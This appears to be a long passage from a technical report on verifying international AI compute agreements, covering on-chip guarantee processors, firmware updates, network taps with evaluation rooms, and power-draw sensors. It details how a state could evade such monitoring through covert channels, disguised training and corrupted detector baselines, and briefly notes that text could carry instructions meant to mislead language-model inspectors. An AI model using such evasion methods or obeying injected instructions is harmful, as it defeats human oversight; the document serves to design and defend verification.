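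The classifier doesn't have to be inside the module. The verifier could check the work later from captured network traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, or infer the type of work from power draw measured from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used power draw to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on one H200.

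### What classification adds to the trusted base

A Blackwell chip has about 208 billion transistors. If the guarantee processor needs 1/192 as many, it has very roughly 1.1 billion, which is 14,000 times as many as the operation counter for five number formats. A slower processor that repeated fewer operations would be smaller. The table lists the main additions for the version with a compute graph on a network card.

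| Addition | Purpose | Size or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Programmable processor | Repeats operations and runs the rules | About 1.1 billion transistors |
| Memory for operation counts | Traces a run across 100,000 chips | About 134 million transistors |
| High-speed interfaces | Read and encrypt 100 GB a second | Four AES circuits in each direction, plus buffers |
| Parsers | Turn kernels into a standard description | About 24 person-years, including the description language |
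| Classification code | Checks the description against the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |
| Update mechanism | Replaces the rules and repairs faults | Start-up code, a version counter and a list of public keys |

The parsers are especially exposed to attack because the prover writes the kernels they read. A flaw in a parser could let a specially written kernel take control of the module, which would then sign whatever the prover wanted. Formal verification could rule out some of these flaws, but the parsers would have to handle new kinds of kernel as AI software changed.

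Petrie and Aarne also suggest running a large language model inside the secure hardware to look for suspicious patterns in the records. This would make the trusted base much harder to inspect. Even a small model with eight billion weights takes 8 GB at one byte per weight, and nobody can read the weights to confirm that the model will not ignore a particular kind of violation.

### Why changing rules require updates

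A classifier needs updates to keep doing its job, whereas an operation counter can do the same job for ten years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that classification methods have to keep up with changes in chips, software and algorithms. Over five rounds of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, new disguises got past the existing classifier to varying degrees, and retraining on them restored detection. In a deployed module, each round would have required an update.

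To install updates safely, the module needs secure boot, in which permanent start-up code checks the signatures on the firmware before running it. It also needs rollback protection. If version 8 repairs a flaw in version 7, the prover could reinstall version 7, whose signatures are still genuine, unless the module keeps the lowest permitted version number in a monotonic counter. An attacker with physical access might also make the module accept false firmware by disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check.

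A prover might refuse an update. Petrie and Aarne propose making the AI chip depend on a regularly renewed licence that names the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, the prover could delay an update for at most about three months.

The parties then have to decide who can approve a firmware update. Petrie and Aarne propose that the module hold the public keys of $n$ parties and accept firmware signed by any $k$ of them. Any $k$ parties can then install a new version, and any $n-k+1$ can block one. With five states and $k=4$, any four can change the firmware and any two can block a change. With only two rival states, requiring one signature lets either state rewrite the firmware in the other's modules, while requiring both lets either state block an urgent repair.

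Whoever can authorise an update can change everything the module reports. The firmware handles the counts, the logs and the signing key, so a new version could report 40 operations when the chip did 100, or send model weights out in place of a report. An attestation would prove which version was running, but not that it could be trusted. Both sides can read the source code before they sign, but they have to do so again for every version, including urgent repairs. Anyone who stole $k$ signing keys could skip that review.

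The parties could limit the damage from a bad update by keeping the counter and its signing circuit in fixed-function logic that no update can change. The update could still misclassify work and leak whatever the guarantee processor can read, but it couldn't alter the count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also discusses permanent limits on future updates, but describes them as probably infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define a backdoor formally and then write permanent firmware that enforced the definition without a mistake.

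### The case for open designs and private checks

FlexHEG's designers accept this complexity because rival states have no inspector whom both would trust to see everything. An open-source processor could fill that role by examining the details locally and disclosing only a conclusion, such as that a model took fewer than $10^{27}$ operations to train. Both states could check the design for backdoors and change the rules without negotiating a new treaty. If the processor also enforced the rules, it could stop groups that the threat of punishment doesn't deter.

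This argument is strongest on privacy, because a verifier that receives only a yes or no learns far less than one that re-runs the prover's training. But the prover has to let the guarantee processor read its most valuable secrets. The processors also encrypt their messages to each other, so the prover can't check them for stolen data and must keep them all inside the building.

The proposal has also become less private. In David Dalrymple's original idea, chips would enforce the rules on their own and never report to any authority. In the later version, early devices are expected to need occasional inspections and a register of their owners and locations, because nobody could yet justify relying on flawless hardware or fully automatic rules.

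Automatic enforcement may even make a treaty less stable. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a state that secretly finds a way around the rules. If the modules only report, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it discovers the cheating, but if they enforce the rules, the other side's chips stay restricted until it can disable the enforcement. The cheating state could also refuse to sign a fix for the flaw it was exploiting. Aarne and Petrie think this might make enforced rules unacceptable to major states, and they expect agreements based on verification alone to be more stable.

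### Matching a chip to its published design

An open design lets both sides check it for backdoors, but a factory can still build something different. In a processor with 1.1 billion transistors, power tests could miss a trojan of 110,000 to 1.1 million transistors, which is enough to implement all of VRASED's logic.

Aarne and Petrie propose supervising the factories, assigning finished devices to customers at random, and testing about one in every thousand, with detailed photographs of some of those. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. This sampling rate is ample protection against cheating on the compute cap, which would take tens of thousands of false modules, but a single device that leaked a model would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tested.

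The laboratory also has to recognise a trojan in a chip it examines. The guarantee processor has about 12,500 times as many transistors as VRASED's logic, so checking them all for altered dopants is not realistic. Becker and colleagues thought such checks impractical even in far smaller designs.

Petrie and Aarne suggest using an FPGA for some or all of the processor. Its circuitry is a regular grid, which is easier to inspect, and the parties load the actual design after manufacture. They could also vary the layout from chip to chip, so the factory wouldn't know which part of the grid to sabotage. However, an FPGA needs many more transistors to do the same work, and the parties would have to protect the layout files and the tools that produce them.

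Alternatively, each rival bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the module would compare their answers as it would compare a pair of simple counters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent. Both sides would still have to trust the circuit that compares the answers and the enclosure around it. Either side could also shut down the AI chips by making its processor return a different answer. A third processor and a majority vote would prevent that, but the two rivals would have to agree on who should build the third processor.

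## Recording traffic and classifying it later

A guarantee processor needs about a billion transistors because it has to interpret the chip's work in real time. Cankaya separates recording from interpretation. A simple device, a network tap, hashes the data centre's network traffic, and the prover keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks random samples for more capable computers to check. The tap doesn't have to determine whether the traffic belongs to a training run, a chatbot or a software update.

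Classifying traffic later makes cheating harder because a prover can study the current version of a classifier inside a module, but not the software that the verifier might run on old records years later. The taps also work with existing AI chips. Cankaya wants to build the system from parts already on the market, deploy it within weeks or months, and keep its cost below 10 percent of the monitored hardware's, ideally below 1 percent.

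He has broader rules in mind than a compute cap. An agreement might allow only approved models, or forbid certain uses of them, such as fraud. The records therefore have to identify every piece of work a model does, including each answer to a customer.

### Where the taps go

A data centre's outside links carry customers' requests, the answers, files and staff commands. Its internal links are much faster and carry the numbers that chips exchange while working together. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, compared with 0.2 to 1.5 percent for optical taps on the internal links. The internal taps would probably have to sample the traffic rather than record all of it. Some internal links use copper cable, which is harder to tap because a device has to decode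 the electrical signal and send it on.

The design therefore relies mainly on the outside links, where traffic is light. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips generating text at full speed send out 40 GB a second, which fits on one 400 Gbit/s link. They assume wasteful packaging, with 200 bytes for each token (a word or part of a word).

For inference, the parties can place the taps around groups of a few hundred chips that have no other connection to the outside. If each group had 400 chips, the forbidden training run on 100,000 chips would span 250 groups and have to send its gradients through the taps, where they would not match any declared work. But a permitted training run needs the same connections between chips. For training, the parties would have to either place the taps around the whole cluster, leaving the traffic between its chips unrecorded, or pay for taps on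 the internal links.

### One request from capture to verdict

Suppose a chatbot answers a customer's question with 70 tokens. Each token leaves in its own packet, and the tap computes one hash for every 150 outgoing packets.

1. The request enters the data centre, where the prover's equipment removes the internet encryption. It then passes the tap and reaches the AI chips.
2. The answer leaves through the same tap. An earlier answer took up 120 packets, so the current hash covers those and the first 30 packets of the new answer. The other 40 go into the next hash. The tap's fixed-function logic reads only packet headers, so it doesn't know where an answer ends.
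3. The hashes travel to the verifier by optical fibre, and the prover receives a copy. Both sides store them.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic. It keeps that record and writes a manifest, which lists the requests and answers behind each hash.
5. Months later, the verifier picks the first of the two hashes at random and sends it to an evaluation room inside the prover's data centre.
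6. The prover supplies the 150 packets, the manifest entry, both requests and the settings under which the model ran.
7. Computers in the room check that the packets match the hash. They run the declared model on both requests and compare the results with the recorded answers.
8. They then check whether the model was on the approved list and whether either request broke the rules on use.
9. If the computers agree, the room releases a verdict. By default this is only the hash that passed, or the hashes of any suspicious data.

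The verifier never sees the customer's question. If the prover can't produce packets that match the hash, it fails the check outright. If the model's answer differs from the recorded one, the declaration may be false or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers produce different results, nothing leaves the room. These last two outcomes call for an investigation.

A hash can still reveal the text it covers if that text is too short. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could identify the token by hashing each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and finding the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one machine as fast as a Bitcoin miner could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 150 packets together makes the text too long to guess.

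### Glass splitters in place of a shared chip

The verifier relies on the tap, but the prover's secrets pass through it, so both sides would normally have to trust it. Optical splitters avoid the need for that trust. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. It contains no transistors or firmware, and either side can inspect it with a microscope.

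A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier gives the prover a copy of them. The prover compares these with hashes it calculates itself, so it would detect if the tap sent part of a model weight in place of a hash. The verifier can therefore build the tap in its own factories without the prover having to trust it.

A malicious tap could hide data in the wavelength or polarisation of its light, where the prover's receiver might miss it. The prover's gateway therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the same bits with a new laser. The gateway could then alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the tap for comparison. Cankaya calls this principle "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

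If the tap finds in the last comparison that the gateway has altered a hash, it has to alert the verifier, but its only link runs through the gateway. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the open problems and also suggests that the tap could sign the top hash of a hash tree, which would let the verifier detect missing or altered hashes itself. The tap would then need a secret key, and its signatures would have to be unable to carry hidden data. The hash-based scheme that suited monthly reports meets that condition. The splitters remove the need for a shared chip, but the verifier's tap still needs most of the cryptographic core.

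### The evaluation room

The computers in the evaluation room read the prover's secrets and run complex programs, so the prover has to control their output even more tightly. Cankaya proposes at least three clusters of computers with different hardware and software. The prover, the verifier and a third party each provide one that they trust. Splitters give every cluster the same input, and nothing leaves until their outputs match. The verifier's challenges enter through a one-way fibre with a laser only at the sending end, and the prover can monitor the fibre for light travelling the wrong way.

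Re-running a large model takes AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Each party therefore puts a small trusted computer in charge of a set of untrusted AI chips. The trusted computer sends the chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares their output with that answer. A sabotaged chip that received the claimed answer could return it without doing the computation.

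Even if the chip repeating the computation isn't given the claimed answer, the prover could invent a customer whose request contains that answer in encoded form, and a sabotaged chip could read it. Repeating some samples on another make of chip, or in software, would make this much riskier for the prover.

The small computers only have to do jobs such as comparing bits, parsing file headers and checking signatures on programs. As a precedent, Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's results before they leave the machine. The prototype sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, fewer than VRASED's 4,621.

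Judging the purpose of a request takes far more software. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors, and notes that the text they examine could contain instructions meant to mislead them. This also makes comparing outputs less reliable, because the same instructions could mislead all three clusters if they ran the same language model. Using a different model on each cluster would sometimes produce disagreements even when the work was honest.

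### What the design adds back

The prover could try to smuggle results past the tap in parts of the traffic that a re-run cannot check. For example, when a server opens a connection, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry almost 15 bits. At 1,000 connections a second, the prover could send out about 160 MB a day this way. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add an active warden, a device that replaces such numbers in every packet header. The warden must store each original number so that replies still arrive, which takes about 200 bytes per connection.

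Some of these numbers must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess them could hijack the connection. The prover and the verifier generate them together. Each side sends the other a hash of a secret number, then both reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them by writing a 1 wherever the bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's. A side that disliked the result could still refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement would have to treat refusals as faults.

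The warden also holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. Without further rules, the prover could still encode data in the number of packets it sends in each window. On a 100 Gbit/s link, this could carry about 19 bits per window, or 20 MB a day, and the order of packets from different connections could carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the order and the number of packets for each connection.

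Storing a year's traffic from 100,000 chips takes 1,260,000 TB if the prover keeps every package in full. That would fill 45,000 hard drives, which cost about €22.5 million at the prices the paper uses. The chips themselves cost $30,000 each, so storage would add less than 1 percent to their cost. Compression would reduce the storage cost considerably.

Guarding the building is probably a bigger burden. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, along with sensors for radio and sound. Deliberate radio noise and filters on the power lines would limit other hidden channels. He thinks the parties can realistically keep these channels below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. The equipment in the evaluation room may fill only three server racks, but the room needs stricter protection because even a few leaked bits could matter to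 the prover.

| Addition | Size | Whose trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hash circuits for a 400 Gbit/s link | About 2.4 million transistors | The verifier's; the prover recomputes the hashes |
| Table of 1,000 connections | 200 KB, or 9.6 million transistors of SRAM | Neither side's; both check the warden's output |
| 10-millisecond buffer for a 400 Gbit/s link | 500 MB | Neither side's; both check the warden's output |
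| Random number devices | One for each side | Each side's in its own device |
| Evaluation room | Three programmable clusters and their AI chips | Each party's in its own small computers |
| Splitters, one-way links and guarded walls | Every tapped site | Both sides' |

The set of twelve parallel hash circuits is about 30 times the size of the operation counter for five number formats, but one set can cover 100,000 chips. A tap around 400 chips would need only one of the twelve circuits, or about 200,000 transistors. The prover's two million chips would need 5,000 of these taps, compared with two million modules if each chip had its own.

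### Repeating a computation exactly

The largest remaining hidden channel is the model's own output. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Such differences can occasionally change which token a model picks.

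If the evaluation room tolerates these differences, the prover can hide data in its choice among the tolerated answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover could leak 0.1 bits per token this way, even when the room checks the models' random sampling. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full speed could then leak about 40 Mbit/s, enough to export a 1 TB model in less than three days.

Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the prover records a few facts about each job: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes during inference, and recording it takes one number per step. The prover must also avoid software in which the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

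Some evidence supports this. Cankaya reproduced a chip's order of additions in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, though he hasn't optimised the program for speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software whose results don't depend on how many requests the chips process together, reportedly with little loss of performance. Both examples cover inference, so for training the parties may still need the tolerance that chip-hour accounting allows.

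Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the prover show that a computation was correct without revealing its data, could eventually replace the evaluation room. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long for a model a hundred times larger. The proofs also work with whole numbers, and the problem of reproducing a chip's rounding inside them remains unsolved.

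### Work that never crosses a tap

A system that records traffic and checks it later cannot stop a workload, because the chips have finished the work by the time the verifier challenges a hash. This may be acceptable for enforcing the compute cap if the prover fears discovery, but it is a poor safeguard against a model that could do irreversible damage in its first week.

The taps also miss work whose results stay inside the building. Cankaya acknowledges that the device only makes it harder to get results out, and that the prover can still start and run secret jobs. Incoming traffic is hard to restrict because customers can write anything, so the prover could hide its instructions in ordinary requests.

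If the forbidden run takes place inside a single tapped data centre, exact re-runs would make it difficult to export the finished model. But the prover could leave the model there and ask it questions with short answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips suffer about 96 unexpected failures a day. The prover could choose where in an 8,000-token answer each failure occurs and so send out about 1,000 bits a day, enough for four 256-bit encryption keys or roughly 25 words of text.

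Wiping the chips' memory would make secret runs harder. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, then asks the prover to return randomly chosen parts of it. A prover that had kept a hidden model in memory couldn't answer correctly unless it fetched the missing data from another machine, and a timer or a disconnected cable can rule that out. Cankaya estimates that wiping takes tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of chips and hours for its solid-state drives. He treats wiping as optional, but it looks close to essential for the compute cap, because a secret training run has to keep its weights somewhere for 116 days.

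### Telling faults from cheating

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or an error. Cankaya warns that a prover is less deterred from cheating if it can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but that a verifier will soon destroy the agreement if it treats every software bug as a violation. He cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous signs.

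The failure rate can help distinguish falsified work from honest errors. If the room checks 3,000 samples a day and honest work fails once in 10,000 checks, the parties should expect about nine failures a month. A prover that falsified 0.1 percent of its work would cause about 90 more, which would be hard to explain away. One that falsified 0.01 percent would cause only about nine more, and could plausibly blame a bad batch of hardware. The parties have to measure the honest failure rate before the agreement starts, and the prover has an incentive to make it look high.

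Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, but he does not specify them. Each step would reveal more about the suspect work, and the last would give a firm finding of error or malice. The prover can also practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment, so the failures that inspectors see may come only from attacks that it expects them to mistake for accidental faults.

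### The dispute over mutually trusted chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to work on general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states can both trust. He argues that the long effort to build information barriers for nuclear arms control succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. FlexHEG depends on achieving this with a much larger chip.

This is a strong argument against a guarantee processor with a billion transistors, but a much weaker one against a fixed-function counter with fewer than 100,000, which is closer to the minimal chips he accepts as an exception. His own design also needs trustworthy chips, though only one side has to trust each chip. He would have each state rely only on chips made at home, which few countries could do. The taps need complex signal processors to turn light into bits, and he expects securing such processors to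 take years, even for one state's own use. That is hard to reconcile with his aim of installing the system within months.

The case for flexHEG is that, unlike taps, a processor beside the AI chip can stop forbidden work before it finishes and observe work whose results never leave the building. It could also keep records for later checks, since *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes logging and auditing among its options. Taps look like the better choice if an agreement has to start soon and mainly concerns inference, because they leave the AI chips unchanged and each side can build its own. But if the parties need to prevent a training run and not just discover it, they need something that can control the chips.

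Nobody has yet demonstrated the complete tap design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway in software at about 39 Mbit/s, roughly 1/8,000 of the traffic they calculate for 100,000 chips. Researchers at Rice University have built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch, but their design assumes that one party owns and trusts the device. According to Cankaya, Amodo Design, which ran the hashing benchmarks, has also compared ways of tapping optical links and begun early-stage experiments with memory wiping. He and his colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

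## Sensors that only measure and sign

Network taps need evaluation rooms because the traffic contains the prover's secrets. A data centre's power draw reveals much less, so the prover might let the verifier take the readings away to analyse. The device in the data centre would then only have to measure the power and sign the readings. Engineers working on nuclear test bans faced the same problem decades ago.

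### Seismic stations on foreign soil

To check that a state isn't testing nuclear weapons underground, other states want seismometers on its territory. But the host state controls the land and the communication lines, so it could alter the readings in transit. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, tried to make such data trustworthy to both sides. He assumes the measuring system works and considers only cheating that manipulates the data, such as forging readings or resending old ones.

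If the station encrypted its readings with a key that the host didn't have, the host couldn't forge them. But the host also couldn't read them, so it couldn't rule out that a sealed foreign device on its soil was sending something else, such as intercepted radio traffic. The station could instead send readable data with a secret-key authentication code. As with network traffic, the host couldn't check the code for hidden data without the key, and with the key it could forge readings. A 128-bit code every minute could carry 23 KB of hidden data a day.

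Public-key signatures remove this dilemma. The host can read the data and check the signature before releasing each message, but it can't sign false readings.

A station that only measures and signs can still hide data in its output. The signature scheme must leave it no free choice, which rules out ECDSA, where the signer chooses a new secret number for each signature. The station could also hide data in the last digits of its readings, or of a timestamp if it included one. A power meter that takes 20 readings a second, with four noisy bits in each, could hide 864 KB a day this way. The parties can prevent this by rounding the readings to steps larger than the noise, so that the host can check them against its own meter.

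### Parts of a power sensor and how to fool them

A power sensor for AI chips needs four parts:

1. A sensor turns the power or current into a small voltage.
2. A converter measures that voltage at regular intervals and outputs numbers.
3. A hash circuit adds the numbers to a hash chain.
4. A signing circuit signs the head of the chain together with the verifier's nonce.

None of these parts reads the AI chip's memory or traffic, so a malicious sensor can leak only what it picks up from the cable. Baker and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the parties could add such sensors to existing data centres.

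The same parts can record temperature, but a chip heats and cools too slowly for its temperature to show much of what happens from one second to the next. Link activity is harder to measure. An Ethernet link normally sends idle patterns when it has no data, so the sensor has to decode the signal to count the bytes. Such a counter could enforce a limit that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as promising. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the outside, with enough bandwidth for generated text but too little for training across groups.

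Signatures protect the numbers only after the converter has produced them. The prover can attack the signal before that point in several ways:

- It can bring in power by another route. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a coil around a chip's auxiliary power cable, which missed the current that the chip drew through its slot in the server.
- It can run a second wire through the coil. The coil measures the net current passing through it, so an opposing current can cancel part of the signal. The prover could even imitate a recording of permitted work. A nonce doesn't help, because the sensor really did measure the false signal.
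- It can disturb the converter's reference voltage, against which the converter measures everything else. Raising the reference by 10 percent lowers every reading by about 9 percent.
- It can add fast fluctuations that look slow. To a meter that takes 20 readings a second, a current that rises and falls 19 times a second looks the same as one that does so once a second.

A filter in front of the converter prevents the last attack. Kimpson's equipment had none, and he calculates that when the chip was idle, misread fast fluctuations could have been up to 13 times as large as the genuine signal. To prevent the other attacks, the parties have to seal the sensor and the cable around it, and give the converter its own reference. Inspectors can also send a known test current through the coil at random times.

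Meters in different places can also be checked against one another. The rack readings, plus cooling and losses, should add up to the site's total. In a small check of this kind, Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's own power readings on 49 workloads with those of a smart plug that supplied the whole computer.

### Estimating computation from energy

For the compute cap, the verifier would most like to convert energy into operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much computation a prover could hide from a perfect power meter. They split the energy that a machine uses into

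$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0,$$

where $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the average energy per operation for each, and $E_0$ is everything else, such as the power that an idle chip draws. The meter shows only $E$.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies widely. Measurements on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format alone made a 13.5-fold difference. The values being multiplied made almost a twofold difference, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

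Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran in a 16-bit format, which narrows the energy per operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The prover declares that a chip is 42 percent busy, which on an A100 means 131 trillion operations a second. Honest work at that rate could draw up to 287 watts, but a prover that chooses the conditions that use the least energy needs only 144. That frees 143 watts for hidden work, and uncertainty about the idle power adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden 8-bit operation, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion operations a second, or 116 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

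This is a worst case, because the prover may not be able to meet all the favourable conditions at once. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that still hid at least 41 percent of capacity. Their upper limit on hidden capacity falls to 5.9 percent if the verifier can re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions.

Even an unexplained share of 5.9 percent is too large to enforce the compute cap on this prover. If the same share applied to its two million chips, about a billion chip-hours a year would be unexplained, enough for more than three forbidden runs. For a prover with 200,000 chips, the unexplained hours would cover only about a third of one run. Energy totals are therefore a useful check on a small prover but can't replace an operation counter for a large one.

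### Recognising training from its power draw

Power readings are better at identifying the type of work. Classifiers that do this mostly use the pattern of the current rather than its overall size, so a converter that reads 9 percent low would distort an energy total but hardly affect their results.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one H200 for five seconds at a time, taking about ten million readings a second. Their classifier reached its 97 percent accuracy on AI models that were not in its training data. Accuracy stayed above 92 percent when they reduced the rate to as low as 38,000 readings a second. The best disguise they tried hid short bursts of low-rank adaptation, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, among long stretches of inference. A classifier trained on other disguises caught between 48 and 88 percent of these cases. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in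 power when training updates the weights raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tested slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson's detector learned only from recordings of permitted work, without examples of training, and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model, taking about 200,000 readings a second. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds.

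The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, two million chips would produce about 227,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The detector also can't distinguish training from other undeclared work, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate.

In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying work from power draw would probably be difficult against a state. These results are more encouraging, but neither experiment included an opponent who adapted to the final detector, and Kimpson found a serious weakness in his own detector. The prover controls the chip while the verifier records the permitted work, so the prover can secretly train during the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 samples. When 18 samples of training were added to them, the detector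 missed all training disguised in one particular way and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

The verifier can test a detector by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. This training has to resemble permitted work as closely as a cheater's would, because the corrupted detector still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training and would have passed a test that used nothing else.

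Using one meter for a whole site would take much less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated this case. Chips that train a model together compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat the cycle about once a second. The detector looks for a cycle like this and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. It found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large training run.

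The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work between updates. With the best version of it, 13 percent of simulated runs escaped detection for a whole day. In a small experiment on a real chip, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93 percent more computation. With that much extra computation, the forbidden run on 100,000 chips would last 224 days instead of 116. It is unknown whether the disguise would add as much computation for a large model.

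A prover could also put batteries between the meter and the chips, charging them in the low-power phase and drawing on them in the high-power phase. The meter would then record a steady load. The verifier could place another meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, whose charging would follow the same cycle. Some operators may install such storage anyway, because rapid swings in power cause problems for the electricity grid.

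Permitted and forbidden training produce the same rhythm in the site meter's readings, so the meter is most useful where the prover has declared only inference. At a site with permitted training runs, the verifier would have to work out how large each run was, and would again face the problem of estimating computation from energy.

### Readings that reveal too much

Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical side channels to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even users' text. A prover therefore has good reason to withhold detailed recordings of each chip's current. If the analysis instead happens inside the data centre and only a verdict leaves, the sensor becomes an information barrier.

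Nuclear inspectors have tried two kinds of system for verifying warheads. A template system, such as Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), compares a warhead's radiation with that of a reference warhead. An attribute system checks for an agreed property. The United Kingdom and Norway, which began working together on warhead verification in 2007, built one that checked whether an object contained plutonium with the mix of isotopes typical of weapons.

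Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe was a template system that used a chi-squared test. If $x_i$ is the measured count in energy bin $i$ and $t_i$ is the template's count, a standard form of the test for two measurements of equal length is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(x_i - t_i)^2}{x_i + t_i}.$$

If the template has 400 counts in a bin and the new object has 460, that bin adds about 4.2. Two identical objects produce a total of about 12 on average, and more than 26 only about once in a hundred tests. An inspector could therefore treat any total above 26 as a mismatch. The whole calculation takes a few dozen arithmetic steps, which is why such an old processor could do it.

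| System | What it computed | Hardware | Could both sides authenticate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS | Whether the gamma-ray spectrum matched a stored template | Sodium iodide detector and a small dedicated computer | No; a foreign inspector would have had to trust American electronics |
| UK-Norway device | Whether plutonium was present with a weapons-type mix of isotopes | Germanium detector and simple purpose-built electronics | Only partly; both knew the design but still had to confirm that each finished device matched it |
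| Kütt and Glaser's device | Whether counts in twelve energy bins matched a template | Apple IIe with a 6502 processor | Much more easily for the processor, but the detector and converter needed separate checks |

Kütt and Glaser found that systems including TRIS and the UK-Norway device had never satisfied both sides at once, which is discouraging because these devices did so little. Even with a 6502 processor, a compromised detector could send false counts to an uncompromised computer.

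Kimpson compares his recordings of permitted work to a warhead template, because in both cases the hard part is showing that the reference is authentic. An inspector who accepts a fake warhead as the reference will approve more fakes. Similarly, a detector trained on secret training passed off as permitted work will fail to flag it later. The site meter is closer to an attribute system, since it checks for a rhythm that both sides can describe in advance.

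The site meter could also run on very simple hardware. At five readings a second, the rhythm detector of Kimpson and colleagues needs roughly 475 multiplications a second. A 6502 running at 1 MHz takes perhaps 700 clock cycles for each 16-bit multiplication, so the multiplications would take up about a third of its time. At the 200,000 readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues took from a single chip, the same processor would have only five clock cycles per reading. Treaty negotiators who want an information barrier that both sides can inspect should therefore start with the site meter.

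### Slower, averaged or delayed readings

The prover can also protect its secrets without a processor by releasing less detailed data. A single site meter taking five readings a second produces 864 KB a day, compared with 34.5 GB from each chip in Kimpson's experiment. The site meter also measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips, which makes it much harder to recover anything about one of them.

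Taking fewer readings isn't enough by itself, because fast fluctuations can still show up disguised as slow ones. The meter has to filter them out or average the signal first. Averaging over a time $\tau$ multiplies the size of a fluctuation with frequency $f$ by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f \tau)}{\pi f \tau}\right|.$$

Averaging over half a second leaves 64 percent of the amplitude of a rhythm that repeats once a second, while averaging over a full second removes it. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector found 94 percent of training runs with half-second averages but only 32 percent with one-second averages. They put the minimum at two readings a second, or about 3.4 if a sharp filter removes fast fluctuations first. A specification that required one reading per second to protect privacy would therefore leave the meter unable to detect most training runs.

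| What the prover releases | What it keeps from the verifier | What the verifier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Five readings a second for the whole site | Activity of individual chips | Detect large training runs by their rhythm |
| One-second averages | Most training rhythms | See when the site is busy |
| Monthly energy total | Daily and hourly activity | Set a loose upper limit on computation |
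| Full readings after 90 days | Current activity | Detect the same violations, but 90 days later |

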